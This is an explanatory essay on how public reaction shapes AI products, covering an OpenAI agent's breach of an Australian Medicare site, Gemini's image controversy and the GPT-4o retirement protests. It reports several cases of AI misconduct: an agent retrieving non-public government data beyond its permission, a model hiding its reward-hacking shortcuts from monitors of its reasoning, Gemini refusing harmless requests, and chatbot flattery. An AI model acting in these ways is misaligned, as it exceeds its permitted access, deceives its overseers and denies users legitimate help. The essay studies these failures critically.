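Sometimes no user is involved. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching websites and running code, often without anyone reading each step. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

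The agent, an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare site early on June 19 and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

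OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the responsible Australian agency on September 10, using an address for tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the Australian public learned of the breach about two weeks later. The reaction was swift. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed that OpenAI had taken so long to disclose it.

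People were willing to object once they knew. But they found out 14 weeks after the event, and only because OpenAI had searched its own records and told the government. OpenAI itself may not have known for about the first eight of those weeks.

This also limits the argument for iterative deployment. People can learn from a released model because they can use it. When a company uses a model only internally, only its employees are in a position to be alarmed by it, and they may have little power to do anything about it, as the OpenAI staff who disliked HH found.

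Even when people can see misconduct and object to it, punishing what they see can make the rest harder to find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from a Google training run. Many models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but it didn't take fewer of them. The share it took without saying so rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

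Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had made it stop. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the run with the penalty was small and "not part of any production model".

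A public outcry isn't a training penalty, and a careful developer can respond by looking for less obvious forms of the same fault. But some developers may train a model on the examples users complained about and stop when the complaints stop, which would reward flattery that nobody notices. Adler feared this after the GPT-4o rollback. Google's example doesn't show that this has happened to any chatbot, but it makes his fear more plausible because the model in that run learned to hide its shortcuts without anyone intending it to.

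### How long it took to find out

One could reply that the public did eventually hear about these harms. Reporters found people in crisis, Raine's parents sued, researchers and newspapers tested chatbots' answers about voting, and the Australian government announced the breach. If journalists, lawyers and researchers count as part of the public, its reaction includes much more than a few days of jokes on social media.

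After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents can get an alert if their child appears to be planning self-harm. None of this came from the outcry over HH, but these investigations were much slower than the outcry.

| Conduct | First known sign | Public disclosure | Delay |
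|---|---|---|---|
| HH's flattery | Release, April 24–25, 2025 | Users' posts, by April 27 | 2–3 days |
| Delusional conversations with ChatGPT | Emails to OpenAI, March 2025 | New York Times article, June 13, 2025 | About 3 months |
| Adam Raine's conversations about suicide | March 2025 | Parents' lawsuit, August 2025 | About 5 months |
| Medicare breach | June 19, 2026 | Announcement, by September 24, 2026 | About 14 weeks |

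Delay matters more for some harms than for others. An extra month with an overly cheerful chatbot probably did a typical user little harm, but it may have been too long for someone in the middle of a delusion. The nonprofit published the October results of its voting study eight days before the election, when it was already too late to register in many states.

Lawsuits and newspaper investigations also tend to need an identifiable victim, an injury serious enough to justify the effort, and a saved conversation as evidence. Raine's case had all three. A friendship that ended because a chatbot assured someone they had nothing to apologize for has at most the saved conversation. The best evidence on that sort of harm came from researchers who went looking for it, and *Science* published their results eleven months after OpenAI withdrew HH.

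## Gemini's images: whose objections counted?

When users asked Gemini for a German soldier from 1943, it drew a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Almost anyone could spot this mistake at a glance, unlike a wrong deadline for voter registration, and people wanted to share it. Google acted within days. But people objected to the pictures for several reasons, and a few objectors had far more influence over Google than the rest.

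### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard at the start of February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini on February 8. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reports that users noticed problems soon after the launch, but the pictures became big news only around February 20. The X account @EndofWokeness posted Gemini's response to the prompt "a portrait of a Founding Father of America", which showed four men in colonial dress, none of them white. The same account asked for "an image of a pope" and got an Indian woman and a Black man.

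On Wednesday, February 21, Google wrote that Gemini's wide range of people was "generally a good thing", but that Gemini was missing the mark in these cases. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, promised to tune it further for historical subjects. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) quotes him calling this "part of the alignment process - iteration on feedback". On Thursday the New York Post ran one of the pictures on its front page, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation on Friday.

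Images of people returned in August with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had pledged in February to relaunch the service within weeks, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024). Google offered the images first to paying users, in English, according to its *New in Gemini*, and ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, and very violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its tests and red teaming. PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported that free users were still waiting in October, though 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* later reported that some were getting access.

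### How the tuning went wrong

Raghavan described two faults. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but made no exceptions for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests.

The two faults made each other worse. A user who got an implausible medieval king would naturally try to be more specific, but Gemini often refused requests for white people. One critic quoted in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate.

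Raghavan didn't explain how Google had done the tuning, and many outsiders concluded that Gemini was secretly rewriting people's requests. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explained that the chatbot passed each request to a separate image model, Imagen 2, and could change the wording on the way. Ars Technica thought Gemini was inserting terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". Part of the evidence was a user's claim to have made Gemini describe its own instructions, but that is weak evidence because chatbots sometimes make such things up. Other users got better evidence by ending a request for an English king with the words "with a sign that says". The king appeared holding a sign that read "black african", apparently because Gemini had added those words to the end of the request.

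Margaret Mitchell, the former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post a second possibility. Gemini might make ten pictures for each request, rank those with darker-skinned people higher, and display the top four. In a made-up example where 30% of the pictures it made showed darker-skinned people, about 70% of the displayed ones would, on average. But ranking can only select from the pictures Gemini has made. If, in the same example, just 5% of the pictures for "Founding Father" showed a darker-skinned man, all four displayed pictures would show one in only about one in a thousand requests. Ranking alone is therefore a poor explanation for a fault that so many people ran into, and rewriting is a better one.

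Automatic prompt rewriting can be erratic. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for "a group of rich people", and it expanded this into a long description beginning "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some diversity. When they left out "a group of", the expanded prompt didn't mention diversity, and the pictures mostly lacked it. The system seemed to react to particular words rather than to whether diversity made sense for the request.

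### What diversity instructions do to history

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such instructions affect historical accuracy. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had paused it, so they used DALL-E 3 and the older Stable Diffusion. They compiled 756 examples of groups who took part in historical events and used Wikipedia and GPT-4o to label the races or sexes involved. Each model drew the groups with and without an added diversity instruction, and software classified the faces.

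On average, the instructions reduced accuracy by 11.03% and increased the gap between the diversity in the pictures and the real diversity by 181.66%. The second figure is large partly because DALL-E 3's gap for sex started small. For race, its gap grew from 19 percentage points to 28 or 31, depending on the wording.

The fall in accuracy is probably worse than it sounds. One of the scores is the share of seven racial groups that a picture correctly shows as dominant or not dominant. If one group dominated the real event and a different one dominates the picture, the other five groups are still correct, so the picture scores 71%. DALL-E 3 scored 77% without the diversity instructions and 72% with them. These scores suggest that it often showed the wrong dominant group without the instructions and nearly always did with them. This is a rough reading, since some events had more than one dominant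 group and the software makes mistakes.

The researchers also found a remedy, which was to have a language model look up the history on Wikipedia and add what it found to the request. DALL-E 3 then scored 78% or 81%, slightly better than with no diversity instruction. A developer can therefore ask for a range of people without giving up accuracy, though each picture takes some extra work. In February, Ars Technica had suggested the cruder fix of telling Gemini not to add diversity to historical subjects.

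### Four complaints about the same kind of product

Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because critics had complained about stereotypes in AI-generated images. Image generators learn mostly from pictures on American and European websites, and they tend to reproduce the stereotypes in those pictures. The Washington Post asked Stable Diffusion XL for a person receiving social services and got only non-white people, though 63% of food stamp recipients were white. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, critics noticed that its pictures of CEOs usually showed white men. That July, OpenAI began secretly adding words such as "Black" and "female" to users' requests.

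The Washington Post notes that companies typically adopt such rules after bad publicity, and that the rules cost less than filtering the training data or fine-tuning the model. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* that Google had tried "to dodge one set of PR problems" and ended up with another. Three months before the Gemini pictures spread, Pratyusha Kalluri, a Stanford researcher whom Baum and Villasenor quote, had already said that developers were "sort of playing whack-a-mole" with whatever drew the most attention.

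Public complaints can easily lead to overcorrection. If people are angry that an image generator shows every CEO as a white man, the developer learns which way to adjust the images, but not how far or which requests to leave alone. The developer has to work that out separately, and Google hadn't done it well enough.

By late February, people were making at least three new complaints in addition to the old one.

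| Complaint | Typical example | Repair it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow a range (the earlier complaint) | CEOs who are all white men | Show a range when the request leaves it open |
| Historical falsehood | Founding Fathers of several races | Match the historical record |
| Bias against white people | Refusing to draw a white person | Treat requests for every race alike |
| Offense at the images themselves | People of color in Nazi-style uniforms | Perhaps don't draw Nazis at all |

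The first three repairs are compatible. Raghavan endorsed all of them when he wrote that Gemini should show a range of football players but also draw "a white veterinarian with a dog" for anyone who asked.

The last complaint is harder to satisfy. In *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, Gilliard (2024) asked whether there was any right way for Google to create fake pictures of Nazis. A historically accurate picture might satisfy most of Google's critics and still be useful to a propagandist. The Verge, quoted by Ars Technica, objected instead that some of the pictures were "essentially erasing the history of race and gender discrimination". A viewer who didn't know that history might conclude that people of every race had governed early America.

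Not all of the mocked pictures were clearly wrong. The Washington Post pointed out that several cardinals considered likely to become pope were Black Africans, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. A picture of a female pope is harder to defend, since the Catholic Church doesn't allow one.

### Who got through to Google

Elon Musk owned X, where the pictures were spreading, and an AI company, xAI. On Wednesday night he posted a cartoon showing two paths for AI, with "Maximum truth-seeking" beside xAI's logo and "Woke Racist" beside the logos of OpenAI and Gemini. On Friday he wrote that a senior Google executive had phoned him the night before, talked for an hour and promised immediate action, according to Republic World (2024). Musk later reported a second call, in which the executive said the fix would take months.

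This account of the calls comes from Musk. If it is accurate, his objections were received very differently from those of Deepa Gupta, whose complaint about Sydney on Microsoft's forum had achieved nothing. Musk had a huge audience, and he also stood to gain if people lost trust in Gemini.

He wasn't satisfied. In Lokmat Times' *Gemini AI at heart of every Google product is extremely alarming*, he predicted that unless the people responsible left Google, the company would only make the bias "less obvious and more pernicious". Adler had much the same worry about fixes for flattery.

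Investors reacted later. Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.5% on Monday, February 26, to $138.75 a share. Greek Reporter (2024) put the loss at about $90 billion, and Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"* put it at about $70 billion. The company had been worth about $1.8 trillion, so 4.5% would be roughly $80 billion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* calculated a fall of 5.4% since the pause. The S&P 500 lost 0.3% over the same period, according to a copy of the story in the DP Tribune, so a general market decline doesn't explain the fall. Gemini's troubles probably explain some of it, though share prices can move for several reasons.

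The big fall came four days after Google paused the images, so it can't have caused the pause, but it may have influenced what came next. On Tuesday evening Pichai sent his staff a memo, which *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) reproduces in full. He wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing.

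The admission of bias was new. Krawczyk had admitted only to "inaccuracies" on Wednesday, and on Friday Raghavan had called some of the pictures "inaccurate or even offensive". In six days Google went from defending its general approach to accepting a version of its critics' main charge.

By then the dispute had spread to Gemini's written answers. One user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, and Gemini replied that it was difficult to say. It also couldn't decide whether Musk or Hitler had done more harm. Google's caution about sensitive subjects may have contributed to these answers, but a false picture of a Founding Father isn't evidence about them. Pichai's memo covered both the images and the written answers.

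### India's objection

In India, the objection was that Gemini's answer was too definite. When a user asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", and mentioned his party's Hindu nationalism, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities. When the user asked the same about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, it called the question "complex and highly contested". For Donald Trump, it recommended a Google search. Scroll.in's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* (2024) describes all three answers.

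On February 23, the day after the pause, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, wrote that the answer about Modi broke the country's internet rules and "several provisions of the Criminal code". Chandrasekhar belonged to Modi's party, according to Nover's *A warning from India*. By Saturday, Google had said it "worked quickly to address this issue", according to the South China Morning Post's *Google AI's answer on whether Modi is 'fascist' sparks outrage in India*.

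The complaint about consistency was reasonable, since a chatbot that lists the accusations against one leader but tells people to look elsewhere when asked about another is treating them differently. But the screenshots were weak evidence of a policy. Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert, replied to the minister that a language model can give opposite answers to the same question at different times. Finding out whether Gemini treated Modi more harshly would require asking it about many leaders, many times each.

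Some of the other arguments were worse. Suchit Ahuja, a professor in Canada who wanted the ministry to intervene heavily, told the South China Morning Post that the answer was deeply concerning because Modi had a 77% approval rating. Modi's popularity doesn't affect whether experts have made an accusation.

Chandrasekhar also had powers that no angry user has. According to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, India had amended its internet rules in 2023 to cover information about the government's business that an official fact-checking unit identified as false. The government could therefore judge answers about itself. Tech Policy Press reported that on March 1 the ministry told platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering unreliable AI models to Indian users. Experts objected that this would stifle start-ups, and according to the IAPP, an association of privacy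 professionals, the ministry dropped the requirement on March 15.

Google restricted the election-related questions that Gemini would answer, "out of an abundance of caution", before a national election due to begin in India in April. This partly dealt with the inconsistency, since Gemini would now decline questions about politicians of every party. It also suited a government that didn't want the question answered. Someone who knew only that Google had changed Gemini after complaints couldn't tell whether the company had corrected an unfair answer or given in to a threat.

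### Would nearly everyone have objected?

There is a good case that the original objection to the pictures had little to do with politics. Users complained that the pictures didn't match their requests or misrepresented history, and people who disagreed about almost everything else shared that complaint. Newton thought there were legitimate reasons to add diversity to people's requests, but he wrote that a chatbot that draws 1930s German soldiers with no white ones among them is making "an obvious factual error". The Verge disliked the pictures because they hid past discrimination against women and minorities. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience the company had "definitely messed up", mostly through inadequate testing, and had upset people "for good reasons".

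The refusals support this case too. You don't have to be a conservative to think that a program that draws a Black teacher should also draw a white one. Albergotti argued that the episode wasn't about bias, because nobody at Google had set out to make Vikings Black and the company had only made technical errors. He is probably right about the intent, but unequal treatment doesn't have to be deliberate, so Pichai's word fairly described the refusals.

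The case that the backlash was partisan is strongest on what people inferred from the pictures. Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", as Eastern Mirror's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini AI image generation* (2024) reported. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, describes him linking the pictures to the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory about white people, and attacking Krawczyk by name. House Republicans shared the New York Post's front page with the caption "Joe Biden's America". None of this follows from a badly drawn senator, and a tuning error that Google hadn't tested for explains the pictures just as well. (The charge of political bias outlasted the pictures all the same, and a US executive order took it up in 2025.)

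Google's secrecy made such theories easier to believe. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) quotes the programmer John Carmack, who wanted developers to publish the instructions that shape their models and "proudly stand behind" them. If Google had published its instructions, people could have argued about whether the policy was sensible instead of guessing at the motives behind it.

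Similar faults in other companies' products suggest how much the outcry depended on its target. Ars Technica had noticed in December 2023 that Meta's image generator also seemed to insert diversity, but this drew no comparable outcry. After the Gemini episode, Axios asked Meta's tool for people in American colonial times and got a group of Asian women. Meta may have fixed this over a weekend, according to PetaPixel's *Meta's AI Image Generator Accused of Making 'Woke' Pictures Like Google* (2024). In March, *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reported similar errors from Adobe's tool. Adobe told The Decoder that the tool wasn't meant for photorealistic pictures of real or historical events. The fault was much the same in all three products, but Google drew by far the most criticism, probably because of its size and its place in American political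 arguments.

The earlier complaint about narrow pictures makes the imbalance look even larger. In March and April 2024, two years after critics objected that DALL-E 2 depicted CEOs as white men, Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times. All 20 pictures appeared to show a young white man. Google had stopped the opposite fault in Gemini within about two days of it becoming big news.

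Influence explains some of that difference, but so does the kind of evidence each complaint needs. One picture of a Black Founding Father is enough to show an error, and anyone can post it. A picture of a successful white man is not an error, so a bias toward white men shows up only when someone repeats the request 20 times and compares the results. A company that relied on screenshots would hear about the Founding Father error sooner, even if every group had equal influence.

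## Who takes part in a backlash, and whether they agree

People who mocked Gemini's pictures disagreed about how to fix them, but hardly any wanted Google to leave the pictures as they were. ChatGPT's users disagreed much more. In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o flattered them. In August, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which flattered people less, and users complained so loudly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

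A company that based its standards on public reaction would seem to have received two opposite demands in under four months. Whether they were really opposite depends on who complained each time and what they wanted.

### From removal to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday, August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. (During the launch demonstration, as Wu recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.)

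Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two main kinds of complaint on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. Some users had built their work around a particular model, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, weaker ones. Others missed a model's personality. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped them through anxiety and depression.

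By Sunday, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, raise the limits on GPT-5's "reasoning" mode, and show people which model was answering them. He admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for work "was a mistake".

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users only, and Altman said the company would watch how many of them used it before deciding how long to keep it. In late September, Nick Turley confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. People who confided in GPT-4o were therefore the most likely to get replies from a different model.

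On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It added that newer models now offered friendlier styles and controls for warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Jones (2026), in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also retired GPT-4o because it had found the model's potential harms hard to mitigate.

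The protest against the retirement seems to have been bigger than the one in August. Wu counted original #keep4o posts on X from August to March and found that they peaked around the retirement in February. When Altman appeared on a live podcast that month, a host told him the chat was getting thousands of messages about GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI still retired the model on schedule.

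OpenAI gave way to the smaller protest but not the larger one. The August complaints came from several groups, including people who had no special fondness for GPT-4o but disliked losing their choice of model or hitting usage limits. By the later protest, OpenAI had dealt with some of those complaints, which left mainly the people who wanted GPT-4o itself. They were also asking for more than before, since OpenAI would have had to keep running a model that families were suing it over.

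The campaign has continued. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a vigil on February 28, when just over 30 people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The demands have shrunk. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that other people could run the model. If OpenAI wasn't ready to decide on that, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete them.

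Developers can still reach two dated versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI plans to shut those down on January 14, 2027.

### How many people is 0.1%?

Quiroz-Gutierrez converted OpenAI's 0.1% figure into about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. That estimate looks low, because OpenAI had 800 million weekly users by late 2025. If the 0.1% refers to weekly users, the number is closer to 800,000.

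Campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure. In a petition of February 2, they pointed out that for months ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically, that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and that free users couldn't choose it at all. Excluding free users could raise the figure a lot. If one user in 20 was paying (an invented share), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o.

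Even 2% is a small minority, and a company can't run every old model forever because somebody likes it. But a group's size doesn't settle how much its interests should count. OpenAI reasonably retrained its models for the 0.07% of weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, because those people could come to serious harm. To weigh the loss of GPT-4o in the same way, OpenAI would have needed to know what the model's remaining users stood to lose, which a count of daily users doesn't show.

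### Attachment, work and choice

Lai's study of the first nine days is the most carefully coded, because two researchers read and labeled all 1,482 of its English-language posts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. About 6% did both. Most did neither, and a post such as "WE NEED GPT-4o BACK!!!!" reveals little about its author's reasons.

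Lai also found that 28% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model at all made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the figure was 52%. Expressions of grief and betrayal did not clearly differ between these groups.

Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private disappointment into a campaign. That is plausible and fits Altman's admission that the sudden removal was a mistake. But the evidence consists of associations within single posts, and 31 posts are very few. Someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them may already be inclined to talk about rights.

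Wu's collection is far larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages over eight months. Wu defined a set of categories and used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into them. About two in five of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reason was trust or an ongoing relationship, cited in 37% of the posts that gave reasons. The style or quality of its answers was cited in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. A post could count toward two reasons.

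The exact percentages depend a good deal on how one sorts the posts. #Keep4o Community (2026), a case file that the campaign sent to OpenAI in May, cites an analysis of the same number of posts from the same months. In that analysis, the lack of a replacement accounted for 18%, and the figures imply that about 14,000 posts gave a reason. Wu later counted 22,879 such posts. Allowing two reasons per post could explain some of the rise in percentages, but the number of posts with any reason must have grown because the sorting changed.

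The case file also reports a survey of 645 people. Among users with disabilities or other conditions who had tried an alternative, 95% said the alternative couldn't replace GPT-4o. Every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it didn't meet their accessibility needs. The answers were probably so uniform because people who were happy with GPT-5.2 had little reason to fill in a survey about the loss of GPT-4o. Some respondents may well have lost something that helped them, but the survey can't show how common that was among disabled users generally.

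Reactions also seem to differ by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, over 90% of them from X. It found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. A larger share of the English posts were insults, criticism of the company, or memes and jokes that didn't fit any category.

Naito attributes the difference to culture, on the theory that Japanese people tend to see themselves more in terms of their relationships. Japanese and English speakers may also use X for different purposes, or the search terms may have found different sorts of people in each language. The gap is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but 150 posts from two days aren't enough to establish how attached Japanese users were on average. The gap does suggest that a company or researcher who read only the English posts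 could misjudge what people were upset about.

### When users protest against the repair

Replika, an AI companion app, had been through something similar two years earlier. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Replika then tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and that companions that used to flirt now answered, "let's change the subject".

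About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and many took the change as a rejection. The reaction on Reddit was so strong that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let anyone who had signed up before February 1 restore their old companion.

De Freitas and colleagues later compared the two episodes in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum, and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". *Can Generative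 AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review article, reports that the rise in negative posts about Replika lasted close to a month.

Because the comparison covers the same forums before and after, it is hard to attribute the rise to people there always being gloomy. But the share of negative posts can rise without many regular users changing their minds. Suppose a forum had 1,000 posts a month, 200 of them negative. If angry newcomers added 194 negative posts while everyone else carried on as before, the negative share would be 394 out of 1,194, or 33%. De Freitas cautioned that Reddit users choose to be there and are probably heavier users than most. He also noted that the method detects words, not clinical diagnoses.

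The Replika case is awkward for using public objections as a standard, because both sides had serious objections. The regulator was trying to protect children, and adult subscribers in other countries lost something they valued. The company compromised by letting existing customers keep what they had without offering it to new ones. That limited the distress, but a customer's sign-up date doesn't show whether they are an adult. OpenAI made a similar compromise when it restored GPT-4o for paying users, which also had little to do with who was at risk.

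### Was GPT-5 really colder?

The August complaints were harder to check than the April ones because they described how a model felt to talk to, whereas the April protesters could show the flattery to anyone who doubted it.

For *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations of ten turns each, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager who wants an AI friend. They ran each one five times with GPT-4o, the intermediate model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. Another language model then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

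GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis (9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41) but worse at avoiding advice that a chatbot shouldn't give (9.28 to 9.70). In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis recognition in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety for a loss of empathy. Their empathy scores can't establish this, because the researchers instructed every model to "be warm", which could easily hide differences in how warm the models are without that instruction. All three models also scored close to the maximum, leaving little room for any of them to score higher. And users were complaining about GPT-5 in ChatGPT, whereas the study tested a smaller version under the researchers' instructions.

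The crisis scores are harder to dismiss because the researchers gave all the models the same instructions and one did much worse. Someone who found GPT-4o comforting could be right about that and still have no way of knowing how it would respond to a teenager who mentioned self-harm.

### Do the two protests contradict each other?

The April and August protests contradict each other less than they first appear to. In April, people objected to the HH update, and OpenAI went back to GG, the March version. In August, users lost that model, or one close to it, and protested to get it back.

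Suppose HH rates 9 out of 10 for warmth, GG 6 and GPT-5 3 (these ratings are invented). Someone who likes a 6 would have good reason to complain in April that ChatGPT was too gushing and in August that it was too cold, without changing their mind. Someone who likes a 3 would complain only in April, and someone who likes a 9 only in August.

None of the studies followed the same accounts from April to August, so we can't tell from them how many people joined both protests. The limited evidence suggests two groups with some overlap. Many of the April critics treated the flattery as a joke or a defect, while many people in the August campaign were grieving. According to 量子位, the main petition to keep GPT-4o dates from April 2025, so at least some of the model's defenders were already organizing the same month others were mocking it.

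Some of the disagreement is real. In July 2026, the coalition asked for the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which other users had found too agreeable. Some of OpenAI's own staff also objected to the model. In a November 2025 post that Wu quotes, a technical employee known online as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and added, "I hope it dies soon".

People who like the current version rarely post about it, so a company hears mostly from users hurt by its latest change. If the company satisfies each group in turn, it can end up moving the default back and forth while the range of opinion among its users stays the same.

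Adjustable warmth should help people who only want a different tone, but it does much less for those who were attached to one model. Four people with AI companions told Jones that the newer models don't communicate the same way, and some were mourning the loss. One woman, Abbey, considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion, Lucian, and credits him with helping her recover from an abusive relationship. She is also working with a human therapist to cut her time with him from 15 hours a day to eight.

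It isn't obvious what OpenAI owes someone in her position. Taking the model away could hurt her, and so could letting her keep talking to it for most of her waking hours. Her case suggests a user can object to losing a companion she values and still think she relies on it too much, but a count of protest posts would record only the objection.

### How few accounts it takes

The size of the campaign depends greatly on what one counts.

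| Measure | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People at the February 2026 vigil | Just over 30 | 量子位 |
| Accounts posting #keep4o in English, August 6–14, 2025 | 381 | Lai |
| Signatures on the February 2026 petition for open weights | 472 | 量子位 |
| Accounts with original #keep4o posts, August 2025–March 2026 | 6,270 | Wu |
| Signatures on the main petition by October 11, 2026 | 23,930 | 量子位 |
| Daily GPT-4o users shortly before retirement (rough estimate) | 100,000 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

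Even Wu's 6,270 accounts are only about one for every 128,000 weekly ChatGPT users. Many people who agreed with the campaign probably never posted, and Wu left out replies and couldn't collect deleted posts. But nobody can work out from the posts how many silent supporters or opponents there were.

A few people did much of the posting within the campaign. In Lai's sample, 208 of the 381 accounts posted only once, and together they wrote 14% of the posts. The ten most active accounts wrote 28%, averaging about 42 posts each in nine days. Fifty accounts posted more than five times, and Lai's figures imply that they wrote between 44% and 69% of the total.

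A small share of users usually writes most of the posts on social media. The Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets from American adults. A company that reads a random sample of posts therefore hears mostly from heavy posters. It could partly correct for this by counting each account once, but it still wouldn't hear from people who never post.

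Most of Lai's posts didn't reach many people either. The median post had 440 views and 13 likes. But 39% of the replies went to Altman's account and another 10% to OpenAI's. A few hundred people can be hard to ignore if they all write to the same man, especially when some of them pay for his product and reporters are watching.

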